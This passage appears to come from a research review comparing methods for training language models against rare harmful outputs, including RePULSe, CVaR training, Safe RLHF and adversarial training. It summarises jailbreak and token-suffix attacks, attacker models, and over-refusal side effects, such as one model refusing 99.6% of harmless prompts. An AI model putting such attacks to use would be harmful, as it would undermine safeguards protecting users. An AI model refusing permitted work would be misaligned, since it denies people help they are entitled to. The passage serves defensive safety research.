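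| Training batch | 50 prompts × 5 answers | 20 prompts × 4 answers |
| Test | 10,000 prompts × 5 answers | 2,500 prompts × 4 answers |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

Both models trained on 20,000 prompts. Some were adversarial prompts from ALERT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and others were ordinary requests from a public collection. The test prompts came from the same sources but weren't in the training set.

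The researchers compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a transformed reward, and a version of RePULSe without a second model. They varied $\alpha$, $\beta_\sigma$, and the learning rates, usually in steps of about a factor of three, and built a frontier from the results.

Every method used the same number of samples, but RePULSe went through the training prompts twice while the others went through them four times. In the smaller-model experiment, the main model received 800 updates under RePULSe and 1,600 under the other methods. In the larger-model experiment, it received 2,000 under RePULSe and 4,000 under the others.

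### What the frontiers showed

Even with half as many updates, RePULSe improved the frontier for both models. For the smaller model, the improvement was at the lower bad-output rates, so a developer who could accept more failures would have little reason to prefer RePULSe. When every method got the same number of updates, RePULSe's advantage was larger and was clear for both models.

Using CVaR instead of the bad-output rate led to similar conclusions. CVaR was the average over the worst 0.01% of outputs for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. For the smaller model, RePULSe did better at the higher values of $\beta_\sigma$.

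The experiments also tested the trained models against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searched for ten tokens to add to a harmful request. An attack succeeded if at least one of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though for the larger model only at higher values of $\alpha$.

These results support the main claim under the conditions of the experiments. The gain over the version without a second model suggests that finding more bad outputs helps, and that reweighting the usual ones isn't enough.

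### Does a low reward mean a harmful answer?

The same reward model is used to train each main model, guide the second model and classify test outputs as bad. RePULSe concentrates on the lowest-scoring outputs, so it could benefit more than the other methods from any flaw in how the reward model scores them. If the reward model gave very low scores to some harmless style of answer, RePULSe would get credit for removing it. A harmful answer with a reward of −2 wouldn't count against any method.

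Zhao and colleagues report that most of the outputs scoring below their cut-offs were egregiously bad. Reading those outputs helps catch acceptable ones miscounted as bad, but it can't show how many harmful outputs score above the cut-offs.

The 20-token limit makes this worse for the smaller model. Asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained model calls it a fascinating question and continues, "As a conversational AI, I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but" before the limit cuts it off. Neither the reward model nor a human reader could determine whether it would have gone on to refuse or to explain how to steal the car, so the test for this model mostly measures how answers begin. The larger model's 100-token limit leaves room for a proper refusal, and its published examples include some.

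A better test would use a judge that was not used in training. Angell and colleagues used such a judge in their repeated-sampling test, which included the original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model that RePULSe started from in the larger experiment. Repeating that test on the models trained by each method would show whether RePULSe's advantage holds with that judge.

### How much data is behind the results

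The CVaR figures are based on only five outputs per training run for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one, or 50 and 150 outputs across all the training runs for a configuration.

CVaR also adds little independent evidence, because it uses the same outputs and reward model as the bad-output rate. The researchers chose the CVaR levels so that the worst outputs would have scores similar to those below the cut-offs, which made the two measures likely to agree.

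That choice suggests that the bad-output rates were very roughly 0.01% and 0.3%. If so, a typical configuration had about 50 bad outputs for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. Counting noise alone would then make it hard to detect differences of less than about 40% between two configurations of the smaller model, or 25% for the larger one. Variation between training runs adds more noise.

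The researchers calculated their 95% confidence intervals by resampling, which works less well with few runs. If they resampled the runs themselves, the intervals from five runs would be about a third narrower than standard t-distribution intervals.

The adversarial test used only ten prompts, which the researchers picked by hand. Each prompt accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate in a single run, and more training runs can't make up for the narrow choice of prompts. Zhao and colleagues are suitably cautious, describing the result as "suggesting some benefit".

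### The return that RePULSe gives up

Another way to judge the results is to compare the loss of return with the theoretical minimum. If about 0.3% of the optimal policy's outputs are bad for the larger model, removing all of them should lower the return by only about 0.006, as calculated earlier. For the smaller model, with a coefficient of 0.2 and a rate of 0.01%, the loss should be about 0.00002. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that a high $\alpha$ noticeably lowered the return. Unless the failures were concentrated on a few prompts where even the optimal policy usually fails, nearly all of that loss is a side effect of the training.

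One possible cause is a side effect called squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how lowering the probability of an unlikely output can also lower the probability of other unlikely outputs and concentrate it on the most likely ones.

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 39% and an insult 1%. A gradient step that lowers the insult's log-probability also raises A's score in proportion to 0.6 and B's in proportion to 0.39. After one large step, the insult falls to 0.2%, but A rises to 65% and B drops to 34%. B was a good answer, and it became less likely only because A was more common.

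*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a very simple classifier, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole outputs. RePULSe's added loss is an update of this kind, but none of these papers tests it.

The KL penalty should partly counteract squeezing, because concentrating on a few answers usually moves the model further from the base model. That movement also lowers the return, so the frontiers already reflect it. With a weaker penalty, the model could lose more variety before the return fell noticeably.

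### Longer training and bigger models

RePULSe has more of an advantage when the main model is near the end of useful training, because the method uses half the samples for a second model and so halves the main model's updates. If the main model still has a lot to learn, losing those updates can outweigh the second model's benefit.

Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on a small computing budget. Doubling the baselines' training from two passes to four improved their frontiers only modestly, which suggests that they had nearly converged. The researchers also tried weaker penalties, where training takes longer. RePULSe could still beat baselines trained for the same number of passes, but it was far behind baselines trained for twice as many, which used the same amount of computation as RePULSe.

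They expect that RePULSe would eventually outperform the other methods there too if all of them could train for long enough. The two-token experiment supports this, since RePULSe did so with no KL penalty. But that model had to learn only one prompt, and nobody has shown the same result for the larger models.

Scale could cause a different problem. The second model learns from the bad outputs it finds, and a well-trained base model may produce too few for it to start learning. It also has to keep searching, because the outputs it needs to find change as the main model improves. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and leave better search methods to future work. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model that writes 100 tokens at a time, so they don't show whether the method would work on a leading model that writes pages.

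A successful second model would also be dangerous, because it is trained to give harmful answers and someone could steal or leak it. The researchers argue that RePULSe doesn't generally create new capabilities, since anyone who can train a model by reinforcement learning can already reverse the sign of the reward. That is true, but a developer who uses RePULSe on a capable model would still have to keep the second model secure.

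### Work since 2025

No independent replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work uses only part of the idea. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe second model, but use it to measure failures rather than to train the main model against them. Liu, Wu and colleagues train a model on its worst outputs, but they draw all the samples from the model itself, so they can train on a rare failure only if it turns up in an ordinary batch.

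## Other training methods aimed at the worst outputs

RePULSe trains a second model to find bad outputs. Other methods train on the worst outputs that ordinary sampling produces, put a limit on harm, or search for prompts that make the model fail.

### Training on the lowest-scoring outputs

A developer can train a model to raise CVaR, the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs, instead of the overall average. With a batch of $N$ outputs, the update is roughly

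$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, r_i \le q} (r_i - q)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_i)$$

where $q$ is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction. Outputs that score above $q$ have no term. At $\alpha$ = 1%, a batch of 500 outputs therefore provides only five to learn from, and the other 99% of the samples are wasted. Getting 500 useful outputs would take 50,000 samples. Zhao and colleagues give this inefficiency as one reason for training a second model instead.

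CVaR training doesn't sample rare failures more often, either. When one appears, the factor $1/\alpha$ multiplies its contribution to the update by 100, which also makes the updates noisier.

Another problem is that $r_i - q$ is never positive, so the update can only make outputs less likely. A model trained only on its worst answers may not learn to produce good ones. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) address this by introducing the risk aversion gradually. They start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples and train it on whole batches at first. They then drop more and more of the highest-scoring outputs until only the fraction $\alpha$ is left. They compared values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, so they kept far more than the worst 1%.

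In the main experiment, GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average score (higher is better) was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. With three training runs each, the difference between the last two scores is only about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. On two toxicity tasks, the gains were smaller but much more consistent between runs.

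These are averages over hard prompts rather than over the worst answers to each prompt. Training also emphasizes hard prompts, because each batch mixes outputs for many prompts and the lowest-scoring outputs come mainly from prompts that are hard to continue positively.

The method made the model slightly less fluent. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a fixed set of positive reviews, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. High-scoring outputs weren't always sensible. For example, when given a review that called a movie awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model generated a continuation that called the acting fantastic.

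Liu, Wu and colleagues improved on this in 2026 by training a small network to predict the cut-off $q$ for each prompt, which avoids having to rank a batch to find it. At the same $\alpha$, this usually did better than Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Their model also takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can choose after training how cautious it should be. In a test on harmfulness with Pythia-70M, a very small model, its worst 20% of answers scored 8.54 on average, compared with 8.58 for a separate model trained for that level.

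The movie-review results suggest that training on a smaller share of the worst outputs raises the lowest scores but may reduce the average over most outputs. A classifier scored each output by the probability that its tone was positive. Models trained on the worst 10% of outputs averaged 0.66 over their worst 20%, compared with 0.29 for models trained on the worst 90%. Over the worst 80%, the averages were 0.79 and 0.89 respectively, but results varied so much between runs that this second difference could easily be chance.

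The harmfulness test didn't score helpfulness, so a model that refused everything could have done well. The lowest level used in training was 10%, and a one-in-1,000 failure makes up only 1% of the worst tenth of outputs, so the experiments provide little evidence about failures that rare.

### Limiting the average cost

Training against a reward model built from people's preferences is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, add a second network, the cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Since nobody can enforce that for every possible answer, they limit the average instead:

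$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[r(c,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(c,x)] + d \le 0$$

Raising $d$ makes the limit stricter.

To enforce the limit, the training software maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. If the average cost is too high, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers lose more points. If the cost is comfortably below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, uses the rule

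$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \eta\, \lambda\, J$$

where $J$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $J = 2$, the multiplier rises to 1.22, so an answer with a cost of 10 loses 12.2 points instead of 10. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, through three rounds of Safe RLHF. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had used to make the model produce harmful responses. Human raters found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related preference dataset, shows the distribution of costs shifting downward after Safe RLHF.

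A model can meet a limit on average cost and still often produce bad outputs. For example, if a third of a model's answers are harmful with a cost of 10, and the rest are harmless with a cost of −5, the average cost is zero. The model then meets a limit of zero even though a third of its answers are harmful. A limit on average cost is the same as a limit on the probability of a bad output only if the cost is 1 for every bad output and 0 for every other output.

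If costs can't be negative, a limit on the average gives some protection, because harmless answers can't cancel out harmful ones. With an average cost of at most 0.1, no more than 10% of outputs can have a cost above 1. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that the share of such outputs can come arbitrarily close to that bound.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studied simulated agents, rather than language models, trained under limits on average cost. It found that an agent could meet its limit while a small share of its attempts far exceeded it. In the navigation tasks, safe attempts either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the cost of the worst tenth of attempts.

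### Limits that come with a guarantee

Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its own limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train on the others with a stricter limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold.
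3. Use the test prompts to calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's average cost.
4. Return the model only if that upper limit is within the threshold. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

At 90% confidence, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost is too high. This assumes that the average of the test costs follows a bell curve, that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and that the cost model's scores are correct.

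In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%, although the trials reused resampled data. In a separate comparison with one trial per threshold, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The extra caution didn't seem to reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts from versions of Llama-3.2-3B trained with the two methods. It judged the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It also judged that answer less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, a difference that is only borderline statistically significant in a sample this small.

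The guarantee still covers only the average cost. A developer could get a guarantee on the probability of a bad output by assigning a cost of 1 to bad outputs and 0 to all others, then calculating a Clopper–Pearson upper limit. One of the experiments had 4,000 held-out test prompts. If none of them got a bad answer, the rate would be below about 0.075% with 95% confidence.

### Limiting more than the average

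*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of the model before training. Its method, RAD, in effect sorts each model's answers by harm score, compares the two lists at each rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. Developers can weight the ranks, and putting all the weight on the most harmful ones gives a version based on CVaR.

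The RAD experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with the paper's own cost model as the judge. The share of unsafe answers was 45% before safety training, 7% after Safe RLHF and 3% with the CVaR version of RAD. But the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, because it ignored the less harmful ranks, and the reward model preferred its answers less often. Another version, which concentrated on a single rank, gave unsafe answers 12% of the time, with large differences between runs.

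The advantage over Safe RLHF nearly disappeared with a different judge. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%; the rest were ties. Those shares varied by about 7 percentage points between runs, so the test doesn't show a difference.

Entesari and Fazlyab limit how many safe answers become much less likely when a safety-trained model learns a new task. For each answer in a set of safe answers, they measure $\Delta$, the drop in its log-probability since the new training began. They allow $\Delta$ to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers.

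Training can't follow the slope of a yes-or-no count, so the method replaces the count with a smoother function. With the settings used, this function is $10\Delta$ when the drop $\Delta$ is positive and zero otherwise. An answer that drops by more than 0.1 counts as more than 1, so keeping the average below 0.05 keeps the share of such answers below 5%. The limit is still on an average, but answers that improve can't offset those that get worse. In practice, the software checks the limit on small batches, so noise can lead to violations.

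In their hardest test, Qwen-3.5-4B learned grade-school math from data in which half the examples were harmful. They then measured how often it gave harmful answers to 700 harmful prompts:

| Training | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad, an earlier defense | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0% | 26.7% |

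The method kept the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged but lost most of the gain in math. On two easier classification tasks, it prevented the increase in harmful answers with little or no loss of accuracy. The method only limits how much worse a model gets, so it can't make an unsafe model safe. The rate of harmful answers was about 35% before the new training and stayed there.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit for every training example instead of limiting an average. It finds that limits on averages make the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts overall, but the increase varies from prompt to prompt. With individual limits, the model had a refusal rate of 99.8%, and 96.6% of its answers were harmless. Its general quality fell slightly, and it won 45.0% of comparisons with the base model. Safe-DPO, a simpler method in the same tests, made the model much worse at following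 instructions.

### Searching for prompts

Adversarial training looks for prompts that make the model fail and trains it to respond safely to them. In its usual form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L_\theta(c + \delta)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the prompt $c$, and the loss $L_\theta$ is high when the model gives a harmful answer. The inner search finds the most damaging change, and the training then lowers the loss for the changed prompt.

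Searching through text is slow, so some methods change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network. Small changes to a fixed list of requests can still miss many other requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) therefore generates new harmful prompts and searches for damaging changes to each one.

RePULSe keeps the prompt fixed and searches for bad outputs, rather than searching for prompts that cause them. Suppose ordinary prompts produce a bad output once in 10,000 times, while a certain jailbreak always works but makes up only one query in 10 million. Fixing the jailbreak would lower the average probability of a bad output by only about 0.1%, so searching for bad outputs to ordinary prompts would help more. But if the jailbreak spread to 1% of queries, it would cause about 99% of the bad outputs. Training against bad outputs to ordinary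 prompts can help with jailbreaks, and vice versa, only as far as the training generalizes.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model to write prompts against a defender model that learns to answer them safely. The tests used Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability. The best versions greatly reduced harmful answers, with slightly more refusals of harmless requests and little loss of ability. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, also reduced harmful answers, but it often lowered general ability noticeably, and it made Llama refuse clearly more harmless requests.

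Other adversarial methods have had serious side effects. In *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), a model trained with latent adversarial training, which alters the model's internal activations, refused 99.6% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. A model trained with a gentler method refused 97.3%, so the adversarial training may not have caused all of those refusals. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training also needs extra fine-tuning on ordinary data to limit the damage to general ability.

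The model may also learn only to start its answers with a refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that such a model looks safe in ordinary tests, even if it would continue a harmful answer once one had begun. The paper proposes training the model to recover from unsafe openings that it produces under attack.

Attack success rate is a poor substitute for a bad-output rate because it depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation an attack needs to reach a 50% chance of success. Two versions of one model had similar attack success rates, but attacking one of them took about 11 trillion more operations to reach a 50% chance. In another comparison, the Tulu 3 model was most robust after an early stage of training, and later stages made it easier to attack.

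### Why the results don't fit on one frontier

The studies used different measures of both harm and usefulness:

| Study | Type of measure | How it measured harm | How it measured usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Tail average | Average score on the worst prompts | Perplexity and variety |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Tail average | Average score of the worst answers | No separate score in the main harmfulness test |
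| Dai and colleagues | Mean cost | Cost model and human ratings | Reward model and human ratings |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF | Mean cost | Cost model and GPT-4 comparisons | Reward model and GPT-4 comparisons |
| Chittepu and colleagues, RAD | Bad-output rate | Share of answers above a cost cut-off | Reward comparisons |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Bad-output rate | Share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer | Task accuracy |
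| *Every Sample Counts* | Bad-output rate | Share of answers that weren't harmless | Comparisons with the base model |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Attack success | Harmful answers, including to adversarial prompts | Benchmarks and willingness to answer |
| *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* | Attack success | Share of attacks that got a harmful answer | Benchmarks |

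The harm measures can't be converted into one another without the individual scores. An average cost of zero could mean that a third of the answers are harmful, as in the earlier example, or that every answer is borderline. A tail average doesn't show how many outputs fall below a cut-off, and attack success has no fixed relation to the failure rate on ordinary prompts.

The CVaR version of RAD left 3% of answers unsafe, while Entesari and Fazlyab's method left 36% harmful in the math test. Both tests took their prompts from BeaverTails, but they used different models and judges, and only Entesari and Fazlyab's test included harmful training data. These rates therefore don't show which method is better.
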